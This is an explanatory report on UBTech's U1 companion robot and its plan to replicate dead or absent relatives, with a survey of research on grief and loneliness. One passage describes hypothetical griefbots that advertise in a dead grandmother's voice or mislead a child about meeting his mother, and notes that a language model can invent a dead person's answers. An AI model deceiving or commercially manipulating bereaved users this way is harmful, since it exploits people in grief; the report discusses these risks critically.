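Each d is one way faces vary, such as a wider jaw combined with a lower brow. The program adjusts the weights a₁, a₂ and so on until the face it draws matches the photograph. Newer programs use neural networks to estimate the weights directly. In *Towards Metrical Reconstruction of Human Faces* (2022), Zielonka, Bolkart and Thies reached a median error of 0.90 millimetres on a standard test, which means half of the points on the face were further off than that. A daughter may well notice an error of one millimetre at the corner of her mother's mouth.

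An ordinary photograph does not show how large a face is. The software can assume a typical distance between the pupils, about 63 millimetres. If a dead woman's pupils had been 67 millimetres apart, her face would come out 6 per cent too small, 132 millimetres wide instead of 140. Measuring an old pair of her glasses that appears in one of the pictures would give the correct scale. The family would still have to choose how old the robot should look, since the photographs may run from her wedding to her last months in hospital.

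Scanning a living relative avoids these problems. In either case, technicians can then print a master head, make a mould from it, cast the silicone skin and add paint and hair. Film studios and wax museums have long used similar methods.

Making the new face move is harder. As Zhang and colleagues noted, engineers normally redesign the mechanism by hand for each face. UBTech could keep its standard mechanism and vary the thickness of the silicone, but thicker skin resists the motors more, so the software would have to learn each head's movements separately. The company also trains the robot's expressions on simulated people, so the robot will not reproduce the mother's smile unless engineers add video of her.

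The robot's body would often differ from the relative's too. The female U1 is 168 centimetres tall, while Chinese women aged 18 to 44 averaged 158 centimetres, according to a 2020 national health report. A robot made to resemble an only child who died young would need a body that UBTech does not sell. The Lite has no legs, which partly avoids the problem of height.

### Copying the voice and character

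Copying the voice is the best established step in making such a robot. In 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a program that imitates a speaker from a three-second sample. It turns the sample into a series of codes and then generates codes for new sentences in a similar voice. Walsh (2023) reported for AFP that some Chinese firms claimed to have made thousands of "digital people" from as little as 30 seconds of sound and video of the dead. A short sample can capture the tone of a voice, but it may not include the person's laughter or a dialect they spoke only at home. Several years of voice messages would give the software much more material.

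Character is the least certain part of the resemblance. A developer can put a person's messages and relatives' memories into the kind of notes that the U1 already keeps, and add a description of how the person spoke. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tested this kind of method with unusually good material. They interviewed 1,052 living Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in each person's place. The model matched people's own answers 69 per cent of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the model reproduced their answers about 85 per cent as well as they did themselves.

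That result is impressive for opinions, but a survey offers a fixed choice of answers. A bereaved son may ask the robot, "Did you forgive me for not coming to the hospital?" If his mother's messages to him don't contain the answer, the language model can still make one up, and he will hear it in her voice. Nobody can interview her to learn the real answer. Her messages to him also don't show how she talked to her sister or colleagues.

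Making a replica more accurate can also make it less comforting. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes a promise that the robot "will never betray you, will always be loyal to you". To keep that promise in a replica, UBTech would have to leave out the quarrels and refusals that were part of the person, but if it includes them, a grieving family may have to hear them again.

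### The case for comfort

In *Continuing Bonds* (1996), Klass, Silverman and Nickman argued that many people keep a relationship with the dead and live well with it. A widow may talk to her husband's photograph or ask herself what he would have advised. They were challenging the view, which many psychologists took from Freud and held for much of the twentieth century, that mourners recover by detaching themselves from the dead. On their theory, a widow's wish to hear her husband's voice again is not a sign of illness.

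Walsh describes one father, Wu, with that wish. Wu and his wife lost their only child, Xuanmo, to a stroke at 22 while their son was studying in Britain. Wu set out to build a digital version of him and hoped to train it so that "when he sees me, he knows I'm his father". UBTech's Chinese list describes families like Wu's.

Therapists also use imagined conversations with the dead. In 2005, Shear and colleagues reported a trial with 95 people whose grief had remained severe. One treatment included a conversation in which the patient spoke to the dead person and also answered for them. Of the patients who received this treatment, 51 per cent responded, compared with 28 per cent of those in a more general therapy. The trial supports the idea that such conversations can help, but the conversation was only one part of a course of about 16 sessions, a therapist was present, and the patient rather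 than a machine supplied the dead person's words.

There is much less evidence on chatbots. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who used them. Some wanted a listener or a friend, while others had the chatbot play the person who had died, for example to say what they had not managed to say before the death. The participants generally described the chatbots as helpful, but the researchers had recruited active users, and people who were upset by a chatbot would probably have stopped using it.

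### The case that replicas hinder grief

艾 argues that a replica lets people postpone their farewell, so they may take longer to accept the loss and to form new ties with living people. Supporters of continuing bonds can reply that a mourner can accept a death and still talk to the person who died. Which side is right depends on whether the mourner still understands that the person is dead, and a robot that sits in the living room and answers questions could weaken that understanding more than a photograph does.

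Research on mourning suggests that the way people maintain a bond with the dead matters. A 1999 study by Field and colleagues followed 70 people widowed in midlife. Those who sought comfort in the dead person's belongings six months after the death recovered more slowly over the next year and a half. Those who took comfort in fond memories were less distressed. A replica is more like the belongings than the memories, because people can touch it and return to it. But the study cannot show that seeking comfort in belongings slowed recovery, since people in greater pain may hold on to more of them.

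Stroebe and Schut proposed in 1999 that mourners cope by moving back and forth between facing their loss and getting on with daily life. A widow can put a photograph in a drawer when she needs a rest from grief. But the U1 can start a conversation without a wake word, so a U1 with her husband's voice might interrupt her while she is paying bills or talking to a new friend. A setting that makes the replica wait until someone speaks to it would remove much of this problem.

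The risk also differs between people. In a 2017 review, Lundorff and colleagues estimated that about one in ten bereaved adults develops prolonged grief, a disorder in which intense longing persists and disrupts daily life. Parents who have lost a child, who are among UBTech's intended recipients, are at higher risk than most. In *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (2022), the philosopher Nora Lindemann argued that chatbots of the dead should count as medical devices, which their makers would have to test before sale. Her comparison with medical treatment is fair, because UBTech promises "structured psychological support services" from its replicas.

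The donation programme could supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose UBTech found 200 willing families, gave replicas to a random 100 and asked the others to wait a year. The smallest average difference that such a trial would probably detect is

√(15.7 / 100) ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

on a grief questionnaire, with an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of that size. That is sensitive enough to reveal a moderate benefit or harm, though not a small one. Psychologists outside the company would have to choose the measures and be able to withdraw a robot from a family that was getting worse.

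### Advertisements, unwanted replicas and endings

The business that runs a replica can also cause harm. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), by Cambridge researchers Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, examines three invented cases. The researchers interviewed no users, so the cases show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

In the first case, a woman uses a free service to talk to a copy of her dead grandmother, which later starts recommending a food delivery company in the grandmother's voice. In the second, a dying mother leaves a chatbot for her eight-year-old son, and it gives him the impression that they will soon meet in person. In the third, an older man secretly pays for 20 years of access to a copy of himself. One of his children finds its messages exhausting but cannot end the contract.

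Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend getting consent from both the person copied and the people who will use the copy, limiting use to adults, and providing a dignified way to retire it. An owner can simply close an app, but she has to store a 35-kilogram robot, return it or let someone destroy it, even if its head looks like her mother's. If the servers shut down first, the company decides for her when the robot is retired. Some users of the Soulmate app described its closure as a death, and losing a replica of a dead relative could feel like a second death.

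The Japanese artist Etsuko Ichihara began her *Digital Shaman Project* in 2015. She put a printed mask of a person on a household robot and programmed it with the person's voice and gestures. The robot stays with the family for 49 days, the traditional Buddhist mourning period, and then says goodbye. UBTech, by contrast, promises "long-term emotional companionship".

A milder design would not impersonate the dead person. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2025) distinguishes programs that speak as a dead person from programs that speak about that person. An ordinary U1 could tell a widow stories about her husband and play recordings of him. This would provide much of the same comfort as an impersonation, and nobody would have to decide what he would have said about events after his death.

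### Consent and Chinese law

In most circumstances, Chinese law requires a living person's consent before someone makes a replica of them. The Civil Code protects any recognisable image of a person, including a sculpture, so a silicone head should qualify. It applies the same rules to voices where applicable. In 2024, the Beijing Internet Court used these rules to award a voice-over artist 250,000 yuan after companies sold an AI copy of her voice without permission.

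A parent who works far away can therefore agree to a replica of herself. If the agreement sets no time limit, she can end it at any time under the Civil Code with reasonable notice. UBTech can delete a voice file in seconds, but it would have to collect the robot and replace its face.

The dead cannot consent to being copied, but under Article 994 of China's Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over misuse of the person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Relatives have already objected to digital copies of the dead. In 2024, strangers posted AI videos of the singer and actor Qiao Renliang, who had died in 2016. His father said nobody had asked the family and demanded that the videos be removed.

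The article is less useful when the family disagrees, because it gives close relatives a right to act against harm but does not specify whose permission is enough to make a replica. If a widow orders one and her son finds it degrading, a court would have to decide whether it injures the dead man's dignity. UBTech could avoid some disputes by requiring written agreement from every close relative and any evidence of what the dead person wanted.

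Evidence that the dead person consented may matter more to people than the relatives' wishes. In *Digital Cloning of the Dead*, Iwasaki (2024) presented 222 American adults with the case of a young woman killed in an accident. Fifty-eight per cent found a digital copy of her acceptable when she had agreed to it beforehand, compared with 3 per cent when she had refused. Most also opposed a digital copy of themselves. The survey covered Americans' views of digital copies, so it is only a rough guide to how Chinese families would judge a robot.

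A separate law on heroes and martyrs forbids the use of their names and likenesses in commercial advertising. UBTech announced its donations at a product launch, so it would need to keep any replica of a martyr out of its publicity.

### Replicas for older people and children

China's Interim Measures, which took effect two weeks after the launch, add rules for AI that imitates people. In the December 2025 draft, the internet regulator proposed banning services that simulate an older user's relatives. Fraud is one likely reason, because criminals already use copied voices to ask older people for money. Such a ban would prevent UBTech from supplying a 70-year-old mother with a robot of her dead son, even if the company had carefully obtained consent.

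The final Measures prohibit virtual relatives and virtual partners for minors. A robot that plays a child's absent mother appears to be a virtual relative, even if the mother has agreed. UBTech also limits every version of the U1 to adult buyers and adult users, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026). A grandparent could accept the donation on a child's behalf, but the child would still be the user.

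There are good reasons to be cautious with children. Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9 to 15 play with a humanoid robot for 15 minutes. Most then said that it had feelings and could be a friend, although it had a plastic body and its face was not modelled on a real person's. Most children come to understand that death is permanent between about five and seven. A younger child who doesn't understand this could take a replica of a dead father as proof that he has come back.

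The child of a migrant worker faces a different problem, because the parent is alive. A replica of a mother might comfort her child between calls, but it could also promise visits that she knows nothing about, and she would then have to explain why she did not come. A video call avoids this risk and lets her learn about her child's day.

Cheng and 艾 do not mention children among the recipients, so UBTech may have meant that part of the programme only loosely, or described it differently abroad. The company could still help these families by providing a U1 that doesn't imitate anyone for an adult carer to use, or by paying for the parents' journeys home. The Pro's list price would cover 169 return trips at 1,000 yuan each.

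## Orders, deliveries and production

UBTech announced 13,361 orders for the U1 at the launch, twelve times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. These were reservations that buyers could cancel for a full refund, and UBTech has not published how many buyers went on to pay. Brokers' figures from November imply that it can deliver only about 1,500 to 2,000 of the robots in 2026.

### How the count reached 13,361

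UBTech announced more than 2,110 reservations six days after the presale opened on JD.com (Gasgoo, *UBTech Ultra-bionic Humanoid Robot Pre-orders Surpass 2,110 Units*, 2026). It announced more than 3,000 after eight days (Gasgoo, *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000*, 2026), and 每日经济新闻 reported 3,800 after ten.

The announced order total rose within hours on launch day. 王 (2026) reported in *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万* that Zhou Jian put it at more than 10,000 early that afternoon. TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026) gives his figure as more than 11,000. According to 杨 and 王, Zhou said he had learned of the 11,000 figure just before going on stage, and about half an hour later Tan Min raised it to more than 13,000.

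| Date (2026) | Total announced by UBTech | Reservations shown on JD.com |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | More than 2,110 | – |
| 9 June | More than 3,000 | – |
| About 12 June | 3,800 | – |
| 30 June | 13,361 | 5,467 |
| 2 July | – | 5,537 |
| 5 July | – | Nearly 5,600 |

UBTech's shop on Tmall, another large shopping site, showed 80 reservations on launch day. That leaves 7,814 orders, or 58 per cent of the total, from channels that outsiders could not see. If the early totals came only from JD.com, reservations there slowed from about 380 a day in the first ten days to about 90 a day for the rest of June, while orders elsewhere rose from almost none to nearly 8,000.

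Businesses probably placed some of these orders. UBTech signed agreements at the launch with companies in media, health care and consumer goods, according to 杨 and 王. One agreement could add hundreds of robots at once, which would explain a jump of 2,000 in half an hour better than individual purchases would. UBTech did not say how many orders came from businesses, or whether they had paid deposits.

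The launch brought in few new reservations on JD.com. The counter rose by about 130 in the first five days of July, even though shoppers now knew the price and could get a discount, and the launch was heavily publicized. Some people may have cancelled when they learned the price, so the number of new reservations could have been higher than this increase.

### What an order committed the buyer to

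Caixin's *优必选发布仿生陪伴机器人* (2026) described the 13,000 as "reservation orders", which is more accurate than "sales". The 3,000-yuan deposit was less than 2 per cent of the Pro's price. Buyers had about two weeks to withdraw after learning the price, and UBTech began collecting the balance on 16 July, the day after refunds ended.

Under China's Civil Code, a buyer who backs out normally loses a deposit of this type, and a seller who fails to deliver must return double. UBTech waived the buyer's penalty during the presale, so a buyer could reserve a robot, cancel within a few weeks and get the full 3,000 yuan back.

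Reservations like these can greatly overstate sales. Tesla took more than a million refundable $100 reservations for its Cybertruck pickup, which it first advertised at $39,900. The cheapest version cost $60,990 when deliveries began in late 2023, and Tesla had built only about 46,000 Cybertrucks by early 2025. UBTech asked for a larger share of the price, so its buyers were probably more serious, but they also made their reservations before they knew the price.

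UBTech published its results for the first half of the year on 28 August, six weeks after final payments opened. In the accompanying release, carried by 财讯网 as *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026), the company named the U1 as one of three new products and said it expected deliveries to begin in the second half. It did not give the number of paid orders, although it would have had good reason to do so if there had been 10,000.

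A reporter who checked UBTech's shop on Taobao, Tmall's sister site, in late July found one U1 sold, according to *优必选困局* (潮涌AI, 2026), an analysis of those results. This is weak evidence about total sales, because Tmall had only 80 reservations and JD.com had far more.

### What the orders would be worth

If every order were for a Pro at full price, the total would be

13,361 × 169,800 yuan ≈ 2.27 billion yuan.

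That is more than UBTech's entire 2025 revenue. If every order were for a Lite, the total would be 1.60 billion yuan. The deposits totaled at most 40 million yuan, and less if businesses did not pay them.

UBTech probably did not expect to deliver all the robots in 2026, judging by its own revenue forecast. In September its managers repeated a target of 3.5 billion yuan for the year, according to a note from the Japanese broker Daiwa summarised in 中金在线's *大和：优必选(09880)人形机器人商业化势头增强 重申“买入”评级* (2026). Revenue in the first half was 1.27 billion, which leaves 2.23 billion for the second. Chinese shop prices include 13 per cent value-added tax, which does not count as revenue, so 13,361 Pros would bring in about 2.01 billion. That would leave only 0.22 billion for the factory robots and everything else UBTech sells, about a sixth of what they brought in during the first half. The managers must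 therefore have expected far fewer U1 deliveries, a collapse in the rest of the business, or much more revenue than they forecast, and the first explanation is by far the most likely.

Zhou told reporters after the launch that the prices left "some room for profit", according to 杨 and 王. Parts and materials for UBTech's Walker S2 factory robot cost about 180,000 yuan, down from 350,000, according to the Daiwa note. UBTech receives about 150,000 yuan for a Pro after tax, so the Pro can only be profitable if it is much cheaper to build than the Walker S2. Leaving out the motors in the arms and legs saves a lot of money, but UBTech has not published what a U1 costs to build.

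Zhou also said that 100,000 to 200,000 yuan would not be expensive for a good-looking robot that could do housework and keep someone company. The Pro is priced in that range but does not do housework.

He expects larger volumes to lower both costs and prices, and he presents UBTech as a platform company rather than just an equipment maker, 丁 reported. Phones became platforms largely because outside developers wrote apps for them, but the U1's presale listing stated that the robot does not support third-party development, according to Gasgoo. Owners therefore depend on UBTech for new features for now.

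### Building 125 robots a day

Zhou and Tan both said at the launch that UBTech would try to deliver the orders by the end of the year. 丁 reports that Zhou's aim covered domestic orders; exports are planned for 2027. From 16 September to 31 December there are 107 days, so delivering every order would have required

13,361 / 107 ≈ 125 robots a day.

UBTech sold about three full-size humanoids a day in 2025 and five a day in the first half of 2026. AgiBot, the world's largest maker, shipped about 46 a day in that half-year. The industry shipped about 19,100 humanoids in those six months and was expected to reach about 60,000 for the year, according to 钛媒体's *上半年中国人形机器人出货量全球占比超97%*. UBTech's orders would have been more than a fifth of that full-year forecast.

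| Yearly capacity | Robots a day | Robots in 107 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (UBTech at the end of 2025) | 16 | 1,759 |
| 10,000 (new factory) | 27 | 2,932 |
| 50,000 (Zhou's target) | 137 | 14,658 |

丁 calculated that filling the orders at the end-2025 production rate would have taken more than two years. The target of 50,000 would have been just enough only if the factories had run at that rate from the first day of deliveries. 杨 and 王 reported it as a target for 2026, while 南方+ quoted Zhou as expecting to make perhaps 50,000 robots in 2027. Both reports could be right if Zhou meant to finish the production lines in 2026 and use them fully in 2027.

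UBTech has experience making robots in large numbers. It sold 16,123 humanoids of all sizes in the first half of 2026, according to 财讯网, although only 921 were full-size. It has also sold robot toys for years, contrary to 潮涌AI's claim that it had never made consumer products, but a small plastic robot is much easier to make than a lifelike head.

That head has 2,000 to 3,000 parts. Suppose that it has 2,500 and that one part in a thousand is faulty or badly fitted. The chance of assembling a head without a single fault would be

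0.999^2500 ≈ 8 per cent.

If the fault rate fell to one in ten thousand, the chance would rise to 78 per cent. Workers can find and repair many faults, but a factory that has to finish 125 heads a day has little time for repairs. Jiao Jichao called making more than 10,000 a very big challenge, and Zhou called the difficulty "historically rare", according to *机器人伴侣价格11.98万至99万，优必选创始人称量产难度“史上罕见”* (叶, 2026).

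By November, brokers were naming specific bottlenecks. 中财网's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026) summarises their notes, which mention a low proportion of usable skins, an unsettled supply of non-standard servos and a delay at the factory in Guangxi. At 24 servos per robot, 13,361 Pros would need about 320,000. Because the servos are non-standard, UBTech has few other suppliers to turn to if one falls behind.

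To gain more control over its parts, UBTech paid 1.67 billion yuan for Fenglong, a listed garden machinery maker that it wants to use to produce servo drives and other components. According to 潮涌AI, the purchase was the largest reason UBTech's cash fell from 4.89 billion yuan to 2.33 billion in the first half of 2026. UBTech can still afford to develop the U1.

Sources disagree about the new factory, which UBTech built with Siemens to make 10,000 humanoids a year. 潮涌AI wrote that it had opened in August, and Daiwa wrote in September that the Liuzhou plant was in production. Liuzhou is in Guangxi, so this is probably the Guangxi factory that brokers later described as delayed. It may have started by making a few Walker robots and fallen behind on the U1. DoNews warned in July that the industrial and consumer lines could share little of their production, and 杨 and 王 reported that UBTech was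 setting up a separate factory for its lifelike robots.

### Deliveries since September

Deliveries officially began on 16 September, according to *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水* (齐, 2026). The article was published a week later, and its headline put the cut in deliveries at 80 per cent, which would match a reduction from about 10,000 robots to 2,000.

Later in the month, a report circulated that the Pro had been delayed until 30 November. In response, UBTech said on 28 September that deliveries had begun, but customer service at its JD.com shop said the same day that they had not. UBTech also told 杨 that it was shipping in batches, in the order customers had reserved.

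Those two answers are hard to reconcile. The presale opened on JD.com, so its first customers should have been among the first to receive robots. The shop assistant may have been describing only new orders, or may not have known about a small first batch. UBTech did not say how many robots it had shipped, which would have settled the matter.

Yongda, a chain of car dealerships, agreed to buy 400 U1 Pros in a deal announced on 11 November, with delivery planned before the end of the year. UBTech told 每日经济新闻 that this was the first large U1 order it had disclosed. At the list price, the robots would cost 67.9 million yuan.

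According to the broker notes in 中财网, 400 robots are 20 to 27 per cent of the most that UBTech can deliver in the year. That puts the ceiling at

400 / 0.27 ≈ 1,480 to 400 / 0.20 = 2,000 robots.

The figure must refer to the U1 alone, since UBTech sold 921 other full-size humanoids in the first half and was aiming for 5,000 over the year. It is close to the 1,759 robots that production capacity at the end of 2025 would yield in 107 days, though this may be a coincidence. After Yongda receives its 400 robots, about 1,080 to 1,600 would remain for other buyers, enough to fill 8 to 12 per cent of the orders announced in June.

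If UBTech ships strictly in order of reservation, a customer who ordered in November should come after everyone who ordered in June. UBTech can keep its promise to Yongda only if few June customers paid, Yongda had already reserved its robots in June, or Yongda, a business customer, has gone ahead of people who have waited since the summer. UBTech has not said which is true.

Yongda plans to use the robots for demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, not as companions at home. A Pro can do much of this work without walking, and staff can keep it plugged in. Some people online had already calculated that a U1 working as a receptionist would pay for itself in about two years. To do that, a Pro would have to save about 7,100 yuan a month in wages, before repairs and electricity. It would need to take over most of a receptionist's work, but it cannot hand over a parcel or show a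 visitor to a room.

No delivery total for October or November was public by early December, nor was any detailed owner review. UBTech's annual results may not make deliveries clear either, unless they include a separate figure for the U1. The company's count of full-size humanoids excludes the Lite because of its height. It also excludes any robot whose main chip performs fewer than 200 trillion operations per second, according to 财讯网. The Pro would qualify with the larger Nvidia boards that some reports describe, but not with the Rockchip processor alone.

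### Discounts, returns and repairs

The launch-night coupon for 10,000 yuan off the Pro was valid until 20 August, according to 杨 and 王. If all 13,361 orders had been for Pros and every buyer had used it, it would have reduced sales by 134 million yuan. The listed price was back at 169,800 yuan in November.

Buyers could cancel freely during the presale but have much weaker rights after delivery. Chinese law normally lets people return goods bought online within seven days without giving a reason. Sellers can exclude custom-made goods, and other goods unsuitable for return if the buyer confirms this when ordering. UBTech excludes the U1 from these returns. There is a reasonable case for this, because the next customer may not want a robot that a stranger has hugged or that has stored memories of someone else.

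However, a natural-looking face and enjoyable conversation matter most to the buyer, who cannot judge either from a web page. The law still gives the buyer remedies for a clear defect such as a failed motor, but it is much harder to prove that a smile is defective because it looks stiffer than in the advertisements.

Showrooms would help with this problem, because a buyer who has talked to a Pro for half an hour takes a much smaller risk than one who has seen only computer-rendered pictures. Most of the June customers did not have the chance to talk to one. UBTech is preparing its first shop in western Shanghai, according to the Daiwa note, and it plans a second display centre in the city with Yongda.

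A dealership network could also help with repairs. A Pro weighs as much as one or two large suitcases, so sending it back to Shenzhen would be slow and expensive. Brokers suggested that Yongda's branches could maintain robots locally and rent them out. With some training, a mechanic could probably replace a battery or a circuit board, but a face motor or torn skin would be harder to replace because the software has to learn how each face moves. Renting would suit people who want to try living with a robot before spending 169,800 yuan on one.

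### The share price

UBTech's shares swung widely around the launch. On 30 June they rose more than 18 per cent during the day but closed only 7.48 per cent higher.

| Date (2026) | Closing price (HK$) | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 102.8 | +7.48% |
| 2 July | 92.6 | −9.92% |
| 3 July | 108.9 | +17.6% |
| 28 August | 83.5 | – |

The rise on 3 July added about HK$8.2 billion to UBTech's market value, roughly three times what the orders would be worth if every customer bought a Pro. Investors were therefore betting on a much larger future market or reacting to each other. Fenglong's shares also rose by the daily limit on launch day, fell by more than 8 per cent the next session and hit the limit again on 2 July.

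By the end of August, UBTech's shares had fallen 19 per cent from their launch-day close and were below their 2023 initial offering price of HK$90. They had reached HK$161 in October 2025. The company issued new shares in July, within weeks of the launch, which spreads any future profit over more shares.

The fall is poor evidence about demand for the U1 because several other things changed at the same time. 潮涌AI attributed it mainly to investors seeing UBTech as an industrial automation supplier whose customers pay slowly. Unitree's listing in Shanghai on 19 August also gave investors another Chinese humanoid maker to buy. Unitree's first-half revenue was similar to UBTech's, but it was soon worth more than six times as much.

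The market's response to the Yongda deal is more informative because that news concerned only the U1. The shares fell for several days after the announcement, according to 中财网, even though UBTech had finally named a large customer. Brokers attributed the fall to investors' doubts that the company could build the robots in time.

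## Whether companion machines reduce loneliness

UBTech presents the U1 as support for mental well-being. Jamaica Observer's *Chinese company UBTech launches hyper-real humanoid robots for lonely people* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the robots are "touted as an antidote to loneliness". No trial of the U1 appears to exist. Research on simpler robots and on chatbots suggests that people often feel less lonely just after talking to one. After several weeks, lonely older people may still benefit a little, but most other groups do not, and some become slightly lonelier.

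### UBTech's figures

UBTECH's launch release gives figures of 90 million adults living alone and 118 million older people whose children have left home. UBTECH also says there that 10 to 20 per cent of people living alone meet the clinical criteria for a mental disorder. It names no source for any of these numbers.

The 90 million is probably too low, because China's 2020 census counted about 125 million one-person households. The 118 million matches the projection for 2020 in a 2017 State Council plan. In a 2021 national survey, about 60 per cent of people aged 60 or over lived alone or only with a spouse. China had nearly 300 million people of that age by 2024, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality (2024), so the number living alone or only with a spouse is probably now closer to 180 million.

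Not all of these people are potential customers for a product that relieves loneliness. About three-quarters of the older people without children at home live with a husband or wife. The two groups also overlap, since a widow who lives alone belongs to both. Murayama and Takase (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* that loneliness arises when people's social connections fall short of the ones they want. A person can therefore live alone contentedly or feel lonely in a marriage.

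The figure for mental disorders is hardly higher than the one for Chinese adults in general. A national survey that Huang and colleagues published in 2019 found that 9.3 per cent of adults had had a disorder in the past year and 16.6 per cent at some point in their lives. In some countries, people who live alone do have worse mental health. Using English data from 2007, Jacob and colleagues found a common mental disorder in about 25 per cent of people living alone and 15 per cent of others, and loneliness accounted for most of the difference. These findings give UBTech a reason to try to reduce loneliness but are not evidence that a robot can do so.

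UBTECH's release cites no trial, and by early December no customer had owned a U1 long enough for a long-term study, so the closest evidence comes from other machines.

### Robots for older people

The best-studied companion robot is Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal. It has soft fur, moves its head and flippers, and responds to touch and sound, but it does not talk. Care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia.

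The largest Paro trial, which Moyle and colleagues published in 2017, included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to a working Paro, a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. Residents in the two Paro groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks. Those given the working robot talked to it and looked at it more than those given the switched-off one. In video recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents receiving usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. The trial did not measure loneliness.

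Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed this trial and 33 other publications from randomised trials, with 2,476 participants in all. The robots produced a statistically significant average benefit only for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation and delusions (0.44 standard deviations). Leaving out a single study usually made this result non-significant. The estimate for depression was 0.20, with a margin of error that included zero. Kim and Jeon did not pool results for loneliness. They concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use of care robots. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (2025) is more favourable and reports that benefits lasted after the robot sessions ended.

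A few smaller trials did measure loneliness. In 2013, Robinson and colleagues reported a 12-week trial with 40 residents of a New Zealand retirement home, in which loneliness fell more among those who had sessions with the robot seal Paro. Banks and colleagues (2008) gave 38 American care-home residents weekly visits from a living dog, visits from Sony's robot dog Aibo, or neither, for about two months. Both kinds of visit reduced loneliness about equally. In 2022, Papadopoulos and colleagues reported that the talking humanoid Pepper did not significantly change loneliness in a two-week trial with 33 care-home residents. Pepper is more like the U1 than Paro or Aibo is, but the trial was too small and short to rule out a useful effect.

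*Wired for companionship*, which combines 19 studies of social robots and older people, reports an average reduction in loneliness of 0.59 standard deviations. But only eight of the studies had a control group. Their results differed so much that the true average could be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.7 standard deviations. There is even less evidence on humanoids. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a review from May 2026, includes only one study of a humanoid, a case study.

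The trial by Murayama and Takase is the most relevant to UBTech's plans, because it took place in people's homes. They recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo, and gave half of them a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the group with the robot and 0.6 in the group without it. The difference of 3.1 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, and less than half the seven points the researchers considered meaningful when they planned the trial.

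However, trained staff listened to the messages and wrote BOCCO emo's replies, which the robot read aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. The participants therefore had a person to talk to at any hour. Murayama and Takase expect the result to apply to automated robots because users of those robots describe similar experiences, but participants said that human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic. The control group received nothing, so the trial cannot separate the robot's effect from that of the attention participants received.

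Automated robots have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which the half with an AI care robot became less lonely than the others. Users of another robot, the Korean doll Hyodol, showed no significant change.

ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot with a screen from the company Intuition Robotics, has reached many more homes. New York State has given it to older residents since 2022, and in 2023 announced a "95% reduction in loneliness". The figure probably means that 95 per cent of the users who answered found it helpful, since an average fall of 95 per cent would have nearly eliminated their loneliness. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot, probably this one, in which nearly 1,000 older adults reported less loneliness.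 The programme has no control group, so its results can show that many people like ElliQ but not how lonely they would have been without it.

### Relief after a conversation

The strongest evidence that machine companions reduce loneliness concerns the minutes after a chat. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reports experiments in which people felt significantly less lonely after a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the relief was about as large as after talking to another person. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect, and a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect. This suggests that warmth matters, as UBTech assumes in designing the U1 around emotions.

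The team then had people chat every day for a week. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), puts their average loneliness before a chat at 36.6 and the estimated drop afterwards at 7.6 points. The drop shrank by about 0.43 points a day, so a chat on the seventh day reduced loneliness by roughly 30 per cent less than one on the first. Fading novelty may explain some of this, but participants also became less lonely over the week, which left less loneliness for each chat to relieve. Loneliness fell in the control group too, perhaps because people felt cared for when researchers checked on them every day.

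Someone who feels better for half an hour every evening still benefits, even if their answers to a monthly questionnaire don't change. But UBTECH promises long-term support, and a week of before-and-after ratings is not enough evidence that the robot provides it.

### Loneliness after several weeks

Trials that compare groups over several weeks are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-year university students. Each student spent two weeks messaging a supportive chatbot named Sam, texting another student they did not know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) reports that both conversation groups sent about eight to ten messages a day. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a student and about 2 per cent among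 those who messaged the chatbot or kept a journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

Sam did improve students' mood, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggested that students also need to give support, which they have little chance to do with a chatbot. Somebody has to dress, charge and move a U1, but it is unclear whether this care would make an owner feel needed. The researchers also warned that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might help isolated older adults more.

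*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games in a three-week trial of 183 participants. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

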